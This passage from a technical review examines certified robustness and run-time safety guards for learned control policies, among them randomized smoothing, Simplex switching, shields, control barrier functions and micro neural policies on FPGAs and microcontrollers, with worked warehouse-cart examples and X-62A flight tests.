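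A more serious problem with the guarantee is that the algorithm subtracts nothing from the radius to account for its two approximations. Lin and colleagues prove that the first, a Dirichlet distribution, is close to the distribution it replaces when the scores vary little. Their proof doesn't cover the error from the second, which treats the network as a straight line. Drawing more Dirichlet samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error from either approximation.

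The group's own results suggest that the error can be very large. Both methods certify an image only if they find that one class would win more than half of its noisy copies. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, standard smoothing ran the copies and found such a majority for the correct class in 8.4% of images, while LBS reported a majority in 85.4%. Sampling error can't explain this gap. If the direct count is right, most of the LBS certificates are wrong about the smoothed network, although Lin and colleagues present the higher figure as an improvement in certified accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range is probably too strong for the straight-line approximation.

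LBS might work better on a policy with little noise and a smooth response. A designer could test this before deployment by running the real noisy copies and comparing their results with those from LBS. Agreement would be good evidence that the approximation works on those observations, but it wouldn't prove that the radius holds.

### Sound guarantees and bounded times

The methods differ both in whether the guarantee survives the effort to make it faster and in whether an engineer can bound the time of every decision:

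| Method | Is the guarantee sound? | Can an engineer bound the worst-case time? |
|---|---|---|
| CARRL | Yes for the network's outputs, but for real returns only if the Q-values are accurate | Yes, the calculation involves no search |
| Lipschitz-bounded policy | Yes, with certainty | Yes, one run of the network |
| S-DQN | Yes, at the stated confidence | Yes, with a fixed number of copies |
| S-PPO | Yes, at the stated confidence, for a range of actions | Yes, with a fixed number of copies |
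| Adaptive sampling | Yes, if the limits allow for repeated checks | Only by capping the number of copies |
| LBS | No, it ignores its approximation errors | Largely, one run of the network plus a fixed number of cheap samples |

All these time bounds also assume hardware with predictable timing.

The methods also behave differently when time runs out. CARRL can compute the ordinary action first, within about 0.3 ms in the pedestrian task, and keep it ready in case the bounds are late. That action has no certificate, and on the cart it could cause the crash. An interrupted S-DQN controller can count the votes it has so far and certify a smaller radius, if its confidence limits allow for stopping early. In either case, the designer must decide in advance whether an uncertified action is better than braking.

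## The case for a separate safety guard

A designer can add a safety guard, a separate component that can overrule the policy. Supporters argue that a large policy network then needs no safety proof of its own. If the guard is small enough to analyse and can always overrule the network in time, the system stays safe whatever the network outputs, even if an attacker caused that output.

For the warehouse cart, the guard could use a single comparison, braking when the reading is below 55 cm and otherwise passing on the policy's action. Even if the policy were a camera network with a hundred million weights, the earlier safety proof for a 55 cm threshold would still hold, because it would depend on the guard's threshold and not on the network.

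Engineers call the use of a separate safety guard run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that focuses most verification on the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic. The main controller can then be a neural network, complicated conventional software or a human pilot. Engineers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof.

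### The Simplex architecture

Most guards follow a design called the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller that performs well runs the system in normal operation. A trusted controller is simpler and often does little more than stop the system. A monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

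The switch has to happen while the trusted controller can still recover. The cart needs 40 cm to stop, so its recoverable region is every distance of 40 cm or more. If the monitor switches when the cart is 30 cm away, the cart will hit the pallet even if the brakes work perfectly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, lists three requirements for safe switching: a justified recoverable region, enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, and rules for handing control back.

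*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in such a system. A monitor that always brakes is safe but useless, so Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, treat the design as an optimisation problem in which the monitor must keep the system safe while using the untrusted controller as much as possible.

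In the traditional design, once the trusted controller takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and used the network's unsafe outputs to retrain it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes switching in both directions. With only one threshold, a cart following another vehicle could switch between controllers several times a second. The designer can prevent this by using two thresholds, for example taking control from the network when the gap falls below 60 cm and returning it only when the gap exceeds 80 cm.

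Even the trusted controller doesn't need a proof in the version that Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) presented in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow that action, ending in a safe condition such as a standstill.
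3. The monitor simulates the action and the sequence. If every state along the way is safe, the system carries out the action and stores the sequence.
4. If the check fails, the system carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

In one of the group's case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

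This design works well under hard deadlines. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such systems fall back on the stored commands when a check runs out of time. Those commands have already passed the check, so using them takes no new computation. A late check makes the system more cautious than necessary, but not unsafe.

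### How early the guard has to act

A braking vehicle's switching margin follows from its speed *v*, its deceleration under braking *b*, the control period *T* and the guard's latency τ, which is the time between taking a reading and the brakes acting on it.

Suppose the guard lets an action through at distance *d*. It takes its next reading *T* seconds later, and the brakes can respond to that reading only after a further τ seconds. In the meantime the vehicle covers v(T + τ). It then needs v²/2b to stop. The guard may therefore let the action through only if

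d ≥ v²/2b + v(T + τ)

If the reading can be wrong by up to ε, the guard has to add ε to the right-hand side.

The cart moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1.25 m/s², so it stops in 40 cm. One control period adds 10 cm and the attack adds 5 cm, which gives the earlier threshold of 55 cm. That threshold assumed no latency, so a guard that takes 50 ms needs a threshold of 60 cm.

The next table uses a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s², with a control period of 10 ms and accurate readings.

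| Speed | Braking distance | Switching margin, 10 ms guard latency | Switching margin, 200 ms guard latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.10 m | 0.29 m |
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 8.5 m | 10.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 75.6 m | 81.3 m |

The slower guard nearly triples the margin at walking pace but adds less than a tenth to it at motorway speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A slow guard can still be safe if it intervenes earlier, but this requires knowing its worst-case time. If the cart's guard normally takes 50 ms but once takes 200 ms, the cart travels 15 cm further than planned.

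The formula also assumes that the policy can't speed up the cart. If the cart can accelerate at 1 m/s², it could reach 1.15 m/s during the 150 ms before the brakes act. It would cover 16 cm in that time and need another 53 cm to stop, so the threshold would rise from 60 to 74 cm. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, a cart at constant speed would need a threshold of 100 cm. The designer has to base these figures on the worst conditions the cart will meet.

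### Shields read from a table

A shield is a guard that lists which actions are allowed in each state. Engineers can calculate the whole list before deployment:

1. The program marks every unsafe state.
2. It marks any state from which every available action could lead to a marked state.
3. It repeats this until it finds no more states to mark.
4. It forbids any action that could lead to a marked state.

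For the cart, the program marks every distance below 40 cm, because neither action avoids a crash from there. It then forbids continuing at distances of 40 to 49 cm, since one more step would end below 40 cm. If an attacker can shift the reading by 5 cm, the shield must also forbid continuing on any reading that could come from one of those distances.

At run time the guard looks up one entry in a table, which takes about the same short time in every state. The difficulty is the table's size. The cart needs only 400 entries, for 200 distances and two actions, but a vehicle with six state variables, each divided into 100 values, needs a trillion entries for each action. Coarser divisions save memory, but the guard must then forbid an action throughout a cell if it is dangerous anywhere in that cell.

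Online shielding avoids storing the full table by calculating only the entries the system is about to need. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the shield prepares the check for the next decision during the current task. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) tested the idea on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Before the snake reaches a junction, the shield calculates the minimum probability that entering the next corridor leads to a collision.

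The method suits systems that decide rarely. If each corridor takes half a second, the shield can calculate for that long without delaying any decision. The cart decides every 100 ms, and its shield would have to prepare for every situation it might meet one step later. With five forklifts nearby, each able to move to any of four places, there would be 1,024 combinations. The time needed also grows as the shield looks further ahead. The Snake experiments used a horizon of 15 steps to test learning.

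### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state a number, *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. The guard prevents this number from falling too quickly as the system approaches the edge. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u when the controller applies action *u*, the condition is

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which *h* changes. The constant α determines how fast the system may use up its remaining margin. At the edge, *h* is zero, so under the condition it cannot decrease any further.

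The guard then looks for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the actuators

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. It usually has only one unknown for each component of the action, such as a steering angle or an acceleration.

Suppose a different cart can change its speed almost instantly and must stay at least 0.4 m from the pallet. Its barrier function is h = d − 0.4, where d is the distance to the pallet in metres, and h falls at a rate equal to the cart's speed u. The condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 0.4). With α = 2 per second, the cart may travel at up to 1.2 m/s from 1 m away, so the guard leaves a policy's command of 1 m/s unchanged. The limit drops to 0.8 m/s at 0.8 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.5 m, so the cart slows gradually, whereas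 a Simplex switch would have braked all at once.

The mathematics assumes that the guard acts continuously, and *Physical AI* cautions that such guarantees don't automatically carry over to a controller that acts at intervals or after a delay. Suppose α is 20 per second and the control period is 100 ms. At 46 cm from the pallet, the condition permits speeds up to 1.2 m/s, so the guard allows the policy's 1 m/s. By the next decision, the cart is 36 cm away, which is closer than the 40 cm minimum. Preventing this in the example requires the product of α and the control period to be at most 1, and here it is 2. *CBF-RL* (2025), which uses a barrier function to filter actions during training, relies on short time steps, typically 10 ms or less, to apply the continuous condition.

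Another way to avoid the problem is to write the condition for discrete steps from the start. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, require that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) · h(current state)

With s = 0.2, the system may use at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step. With s = 1, the guard intervenes only to stop the system crossing the edge.

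The group, which works at Bosch, tested this guard on an electric motor with a control period of 150 µs, where it had to keep two currents within limits. With so few variables, the researchers could solve the quadratic program in advance for every possible input. The solution divides the inputs into 127 regions, each with its own simple formula, so the guard only has to find the right region and evaluate the formula. This took between 14.5 and 23.7 µs on average, depending on *s*, and at most 28.04 µs over all the regions. This maximum is a proper worst-case time, and it would fit even into a tokamak's 0.1 ms period. However, a tokamak has many more variables, and the motor test used step changes in voltage as commands rather than the output of a learned policy.

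This advantage quickly disappears as systems get larger. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the standard method had not found the exact safe region after 24 hours. An approximate method took about a second, but the guard then had to solve a quadratic program with 55 unknowns at every step, which took 3.4 ms on average (standard deviation 1.7 ms).

Sometimes the program has no solution. If one obstacle requires the cart to move no faster than 0.2 m/s and a vehicle approaching from behind requires at least 0.5 m/s, no speed satisfies both. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this as a central problem of the method, along with systems getting stuck near the edge of the safe region. Designers often let the guard break the condition at a penalty, as the deployed filter does in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety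 Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). The guard then always produces an action, but the review points out that this turns strict safety into another penalty term to tune.

### Predictive safety filters

A barrier condition applies only to the next instant, so someone has to find a function *h* that accounts for everything that could happen later. A predictive safety filter instead searches at every step for a backup path that the system could follow after the proposed action. The path must respect every limit and end in a region known to be safe. If the filter finds none, it looks for a similar action that has one.

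*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) applies the method in simulation to a policy that can hold several plans at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The filter solves a nonlinear optimisation problem at every step, looking one or two seconds ahead. In one test, the unfiltered policy followed its initial choice of the right-hand side and collided after about five seconds. An alternative design filtered each plan separately and chose the best, but needed one optimisation per plan.

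*Shield-Loco* (2026) reduces the average computation needed to guard walking robots. It simulates the planned footsteps with the policy in control and searches for other footsteps only if the simulation predicts a violation. The average time of such a guard can mislead a designer, because the guard takes longest when it predicts a violation. If the simulation takes 2 ms, the search takes 15 ms and the guard searches on 1% of steps, the average is 2.15 ms, but the guard still needs 17 ms when the robot is about to fall.

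The search time can also vary, because most solvers improve an answer step by step until it is good enough. Wabersich and colleagues tested a filter on simulated steering that looked 80 steps, or four seconds, ahead. It took 5.95 ms per decision, well within the 50 ms control period. They also trained a neural network to imitate the barrier function. Evaluating the network at 128 possible steering commands took 5.47 ms, only slightly less, but the amount of computation is fixed. However, this method has a weaker guarantee, that the vehicle stays near the safe region rather than inside it.

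### Measured times

Several recent guards work without using the policy's internal details. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) measured one on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Over 27,000 steps, the guard took 1.59 ms on average, about 80% of the 1.99 ms that the policy and guard took together. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports about 3 ms for a learned guard on a real car, where it slowed a human driver before bends and kept the car on the track.

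Guards that work from images and written instructions are much slower. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that estimates danger from a network's internal summary of a scene. One version replaces a dangerous action with one from a separately trained safe policy, which takes about 43 ms. A second version compares 200 candidate actions and picks the safe one closest to the original. It preserved task performance at least as well as the first in six of eight settings, but took more than four times the 50 ms control period. The simulator waited for the guard, which a physical robot can't do.

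| Guard | Time per decision | Control period | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed barrier function, Wabersich and colleagues | 28.04 µs at most | 150 µs | Real electric motor |
| Cruise-control filter, *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* | 1.59 ms on average | Not stated | Simulation |
| Learned barrier function, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* | About 3 ms | Not stated | Real car with a human driver |
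| Barrier function for ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues | 3.4 ms on average | 100 ms | Simulation |
| Steering filter with a four-second horizon, Wabersich and colleagues | 5.95 ms | 50 ms | Simulation |
| Image-based guard, direct replacement, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* | About 43 ms on average | 50 ms | Simulation |
| Image-based guard, 200 candidates, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* | Over 200 ms | 50 ms | Simulation |

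Only the motor's guard has an upper bound on its running time. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) explains that timing measurements of a neural barrier function don't provide one, because the time depends on which ReLUs are on and how long the quadratic program's search takes. To get a bound, engineers would have to analyse the program on the hardware they intend to use.

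The guard must also have guaranteed processor time when the policy is busy. *Physical AI* describes systems in which a slow policy proposes actions and a faster layer checks them, and suggests reserving memory bandwidth for the guard or running it on a separate real-time controller. Without such isolation, a large policy network could delay the guard meant to override it.

### Tests on aircraft and robots

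Guards over human pilots are an established technology. Automatic ground collision avoidance on fighter jets predicts when an aircraft will hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The best-documented tests with learned policies use the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 whose flight software engineers can change quickly.

In December 2022, learned controllers piloted the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). An official said the aircraft's "safety trip system" let the team update a controller and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. This supports the claim that a guard makes the safety case independent of the network.

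DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that the first dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 followed in 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, and that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could independently disengage the learned controller but never had to during the dogfights. According to a programme update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team tested the controllers' compliance with safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods".

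A human pilot is a flexible fallback, but an engineer cannot analyse a pilot or fit one into a small robot. The best evidence for an automatic guard on the same aircraft comes from *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026). In September 2024, they ran 14 test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot took the place of the learned policy and tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration.

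Their guard repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, from the aircraft's current state. It takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, *h*, and blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive

If *h* is a time margin of 2 s and β is 0.5 per second, the backup has a 37% share of control. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Unlike most barrier methods, this one needs no optimisation and no gradient of *h*, so it is practical for a model with eight state variables.

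The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits in every test. Its acceleration exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model represents. The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model, and suggest adding a margin or modeling the actuators more accurately.

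Tests of the automatic guard with a learned policy have mostly used simulators or smaller machines. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) added a barrier guard to a controller trained by reinforcement learning and tested an evasive manoeuvre on a detailed model of the X-62A. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used real drones in place of spacecraft and flew the policy without changing it after training.

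The X-62A tests in 2026 came closer to combining the two on a full-size jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that a learned controller using live infrared data intercepted a real aircraft 27 times over eight flights. This exposed the controller to real sensor errors, but not to deliberate attacks. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that in April tested safety rules that prevent autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by the user, but it gives no intervention rates. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that such test flights still carry a human safety pilot.

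### When the guard reads the same false sensor

None of these flights tested the main security objection, which is that a guard that reads the same falsified sensor as the policy is vulnerable to the same attack. The false reading of 52 cm that defeated the cart's original policy would also defeat a guard with the same 50 cm threshold.

A separate guard can have its own sensor. This is easier for the guard than for the policy, because the guard needs only a distance and a speed, while the policy may need a full camera image. An attacker must then falsify both sensors consistently.

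*LQG Reference Tracking with Safety and Reachability Guarantees* (2021) extends this to systems where nobody knows which sensors are giving false readings. The controller keeps one estimate of the state for each possible attack, ignoring the sensors that attack would affect. Suppose the cart has three distance sensors. Two report the true distance of 48 cm, and the third, which the attacker controls, reports 80 cm. If each estimate ignores one sensor and averages the other two, the estimates are 48, 64 and 64 cm. A guard will brake here if it requires an action to be safe for every estimate.

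An attacker can easily make the same guard stop the cart needlessly. When the true distance is 100 cm, a false report of 0 cm reduces two of the estimates to 50 cm and makes the cart brake. The number of estimates also grows quickly. If any three of ten sensors could be false, the controller must compute 120 estimates within the control period.

Where a second sensor isn't available, the guard can allow for errors in the one it has. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) tightens the barrier condition for an estimated state x̂:

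∇h(x̂) · (f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂)

The terms *a* and *b* grow with the largest possible measurement error. For the cart that can change speed instantly, *b* is zero and *a* is αε, so the limit becomes u ≤ α(d − ε − 0.4). With α = 2 per second and a maximum error of 5 cm, the cart may travel at up to 0.7 m/s on a reading of 80 cm, compared with 0.8 m/s before. It stops when the reading is 45 cm, so the true distance is never below 40 cm. If the reading is 5 cm too low, the cart stops 50 cm away and may never reach the pallet it was meant to collect.

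In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined this condition with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) allows for measurement errors and outside disturbances when the controller is digital and so acts only at intervals. The researchers were addressing faulty perception, but their proofs hold for any error within the limit, including one chosen by an attacker.

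*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that its controller preserves the original safe region only when errors are small, and warns that raising the controller's gains too far makes it overreact to tiny changes. A laser scanner's errors can be much larger. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (2022) describes attacks that insert false points at chosen places in a scan, and notes that researchers have paid less attention to attackers who also falsify a vehicle's measurements of its own motion. Such an attacker would defeat the cart's check of distance against wheel speed.

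*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) handles attacks on a drone's motor but describes provable safety under sensor attacks as an open problem. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) has since given conditions that guarantee safety under sensor attacks for discrete-time linear systems. Most vehicles and robots are not linear, so the conditions apply to them only approximately.

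### False interventions and missing fallbacks

A guard can also cause problems by intervening when there is no danger. If the cart's guard brakes unnecessarily in 0.1% of decisions, it does so 36 times an hour. An attacker can raise this rate by feeding the guard false readings that indicate danger, and widening the guard's margin to protect against false readings makes this attack easier.

The X-62A flights showed milder versions of the problem. The guard began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but chose to leave more control with the pilot.

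A guard that looks further ahead can make fewer unnecessary corrections. An ordinary barrier guard makes the smallest change now, even if it will have to make a large one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections, which roughly halved the average intervention effort over 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases. The original barrier condition stays in place, so an error in the estimate can make the guard less efficient but not unsafe, provided the model of the system is correct.

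Training can also reduce how much correction the policy needs. *CBF-RL* penalises the policy whenever the guard steps in during training. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) measured how much of a system's safety comes from its policy and how much from its guard. One rule-based controller had a violation rate of 0.736 before filtering and 0.302 afterwards. The filtered rate was unremarkable among the controllers tested, so testing only the complete system would have hidden how bad the controller was. Training that took interventions into account reduced both the policy's own violations and its reliance on the guard. The policy's own safety matters for security because an attacker who blinds the guard leaves the system dependent on the policy alone.

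Some systems have no safe action for the guard to choose. A cart can stop, but an aircraft can't, and a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-step. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most guards still intervene in an all-or-nothing way, which causes the most trouble for machines like these. Even the X-62A's carefully chosen turn made the aircraft lose speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack.

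Emergency braking is not always safe either, since another car may be following closely. The 2026 cruise-control study says that its recorded interventions don't show that the fallback preserves safety. On the EXL-50U tokamak, the normal control system could take over from the learned policy, but it would have to do so while it could still bring the plasma back under control. An instability that grows within milliseconds leaves a guard little time to decide.

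## The case for a smaller and faster network

Supporters of smaller networks want to speed up the policy to leave more of the control period for a defence. If the network runs quickly enough and always takes the same time, a defence that was too slow can meet the deadline without changes to its mathematics.

Randomized smoothing shows how much a faster network could help. A network that takes 0.25 ms can process 18 noisy copies of the input in the 4.5 ms left in the worst-case budget, and the best action must then lead by 58% of the value range to be certified. A network that takes 10 µs can process 450 copies, which lowers the required lead to 12%. A chip that starts a new run every 10 ns could process 450,000 copies, which would lower it to 0.4%. The smoothing algorithms described earlier that need less computation would save more time.

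A policy that reads a dozen sensor values may be small enough for such speeds, though policies that read whole Atari screens are far too large. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) built policies that control simulated robots and could produce 100 million actions a second. They suggest that a controller could use the spare speed to look ahead or run safety checks.

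### What each technique saves

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers. Storing them as 8-bit whole numbers takes a quarter of the memory and allows simpler circuits for arithmetic. The quantised network performs the same operations for every observation.

Pruning removes weights that have little effect on the output. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) cites studies that removed over 95% of a policy's weights without lowering its return. The reduction in running time can be much smaller, because most hardware processes weights in regular blocks and can't easily skip removed weights scattered among them. Removing whole neurons avoids this problem, since it leaves an ordinary network with smaller layers.

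Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. The run time then depends only on the small network's size, but the two networks may choose different actions in situations that were rare in training.

Early exit adds outputs partway through the network and stops the computation as soon as one of them reaches a confidence threshold. Suppose a network has ten layers that take 0.1 ms each, and 90% of observations exit after three layers. The average time falls from 1 ms to 0.37 ms, plus the time spent checking whether to exit. The worst case is still 1 ms plus the checking time, so early exit, like adaptive sampling, saves no time under a hard deadline. An attacker may also be able to choose observations that never exit early.

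Batching speeds up smoothing, but it helps less when one graphics card serves several robots, because the first observation to arrive has to wait for the others.

| Technique | What it saves | Does the run time depend on the observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Memory and time per operation | No |
| Pruning | Memory and some operations | No, unless the hardware skips zeros as it finds them |
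| Distillation | Memory and operations | No |
| Early exit | Average time only | Yes |
| Batching | Time per input, when many arrive together | No, but it can depend on other users' requests |

### Hardware with steady timing

A shared graphics card can take different amounts of time to run the same network. Several programs may compete for its processing units and memory, and it may lower its clock speed when it gets hot. Sharing a server made the run times in the *CROP* tests vary more than fourfold. Reserving a card for one controller removes some of this variation, but the driver and operating system can still add delays that are hard to bound.

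A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits the designer can configure. Each layer of the network can have its own circuit, so no other program competes for it. In Kresse and Lampert's quantised design, the weights and intermediate results stay on the chip, so external memory adds no delay. The designer can count the clock cycles between input and output. At 100 MHz each cycle takes 10 ns, so a policy that needs 21 cycles takes 210 ns.

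A microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory, is cheaper and easier to program. It runs instructions in order and usually has simpler caches than a desktop processor, or none. Other tasks can still interrupt the policy, so the engineer has to give it a high priority and include any remaining interruptions in the worst-case time.

### Micro neural policies

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) investigates how small a useful policy can be. Its networks have two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. Some balance a pole on a cart, and others fly a quadrotor by setting the thrust of its four rotors. The researchers timed each network 1,000 times on a microcontroller running at 128 MHz. The last column below shows how many runs would fit into the 4.5 ms budget.

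| Neurons per hidden layer | Cartpole, average time | Quadrotor, average time | Cartpole runs in 4.5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3 µs | 19.1 µs | 438 |
| 4 | 19.7 µs | 28.8 µs | 228 |
| 8 | 39.5 µs | 51.7 µs | 113 |
| 16 | 81.3 µs | 108.8 µs | 55 |
| 32 | 219.3 µs | 255.7 µs | 20 |

Cartpole networks with up to eight neurons per layer therefore take about 10 to 40 µs. They could process the 100 noisy copies that S-DQN and S-PPO use if generating the noise took little time. The largest networks are hardly faster than the 0.25 ms network in the earlier examples.

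The times also suggest an easy improvement, which is to replace tanh, the curved function that each hidden neuron applies to its result. Doubling the number of neurons per layer from 8 to 16 roughly triples the multiplications but only doubles the time, so most of the time is probably spent on tanh. A ReLU or a small lookup table would be much quicker.

The standard deviation of each network's run time was below 24 ns, or about three clock cycles. Cao and colleagues explain that the networks have a fixed size and no data-dependent branches. Code like this makes the worst-case execution time much easier to calculate.

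The training method is an evolution strategy, an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. The program repeatedly adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change from a second copy, and tries both policies in simulation. It uses the results from many such pairs to adjust the weights. A separate program then tests the trained policy in randomly drawn scenarios. If the policy fails in a scenario, that scenario is added to the training set and training resumes. If the policy passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process.

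A policy that passes has this guarantee, at 99% confidence:

P(safety violation, or return below the stated bound) ≤ 1%

The probability refers to a complete simulated run of fixed length, with random disturbances and a starting state drawn uniformly at random from the verified region. The simplest test that would support such a claim is 459 random runs without a failure, because a policy that failed in more than 1% of runs would pass it less than 1% of the time.

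The guarantee doesn't cover an observation attack. The simulated sensor noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the reading, so it almost disappears near the balance point, where the readings are close to zero. When the pole leans by 0.02 radians, a typical error is only 0.001 radians, and an attacker could add a much larger one.

With such small networks, two versions of ordinary deep reinforcement learning produced a verifiable policy in only 6 of 40 cases across both tasks, two control rates and five network sizes, although their test required only safety within the initial region. The two versions of the evolution strategy succeeded in 37 of 40. However, the evolution strategy ran on up to 1,000 processor cores and took over ten hours for some quadrotor policies, while the reinforcement learning runs took about three hours on one core, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better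 with equal computing time.

On real machines, networks that controlled the machine alone stabilised the cart and flew the quadrotor through its waypoints. A second design, in which the network adds a correction to a conventional controller, passed the statistical test at every network size but crashed the real quadrotor at both 50 and 100 Hz. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to differences between the real aircraft and the model behind the conventional controller. They warn that such differences can prevent the guarantee from holding on physical hardware.

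### Policies built as circuits

Reuer and colleagues showed with their qubit controller that a learned policy can meet a deadline of less than a microsecond on a real system. Kresse and Lampert have since designed circuits for more complicated tasks, such as making simulated robots walk, hop or run.

The researchers' quantised policies use only two or three bits for each weight and intermediate value in the hidden layers. Rounding a finished network this coarsely often ruins it, so they applied the rounding throughout training. For each robot, they looked for the smallest network whose average return stayed within one standard deviation of the full-precision average.

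Their later design, the Differentiable Weightless Controller, replaces multiplication with lookup tables. It first converts each sensor reading into 63 bits, each recording whether the reading is above a particular threshold. With thresholds at 40, 50 and 60 cm, for example, a reading of 52 cm would become 1, 1, 0. Each artificial neuron then uses six bits to look up one of 64 stored values, each 0 or 1. The circuit counts the ones in the final layer and converts the count into an action.

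| Simulated robot | Quantised network | Its latency | Latency with lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 16 hidden neurons per layer, 2 bits | 0.2 µs | 0.03 µs |
| Ant | 64 hidden neurons per layer, 2 bits | 2.3 µs | 0.02 µs |
| Humanoid | 16 hidden neurons per layer, 3 bits | 15.4 µs | 0.02 µs |
| Walker2d | 128 hidden neurons per layer, 2 bits | 162.2 µs | 0.03 µs |
| HalfCheetah | 256 hidden neurons per layer, 3 bits | 243.2 µs | 0.03 µs |

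On four of the robots, the lookup tables achieved returns similar to those of full-precision networks. On HalfCheetah, their median return was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the full-precision networks. A much larger version of the tables reached 10,300.

The latencies in the table come from chip-design software, and no physical robot used the circuits. The latencies also exclude the connections to sensors and motors and some of the input and output conversion. In a real controller, these parts could easily take longer than the 20 to 30 ns spent in the lookup tables. Kresse and Lampert acknowledge that sensing and actuation usually limit the control rate. The quantised designs take lists of sensor values as input, and they leave policies that use camera images to future work.

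### When rounding changes the action

Rounding a network's weights can invalidate an earlier proof. Suppose the warehouse cart continues when this score is zero or more:

score(d) = 0.2d − 11

The threshold is 55 cm, which the earlier proof showed to be safe against a 5 cm attack. To save memory, an engineer rounds the numbers to multiples of 0.25. The 11 stays the same, but 0.2 becomes 0.25:

rounded score(d) = 0.25d − 11

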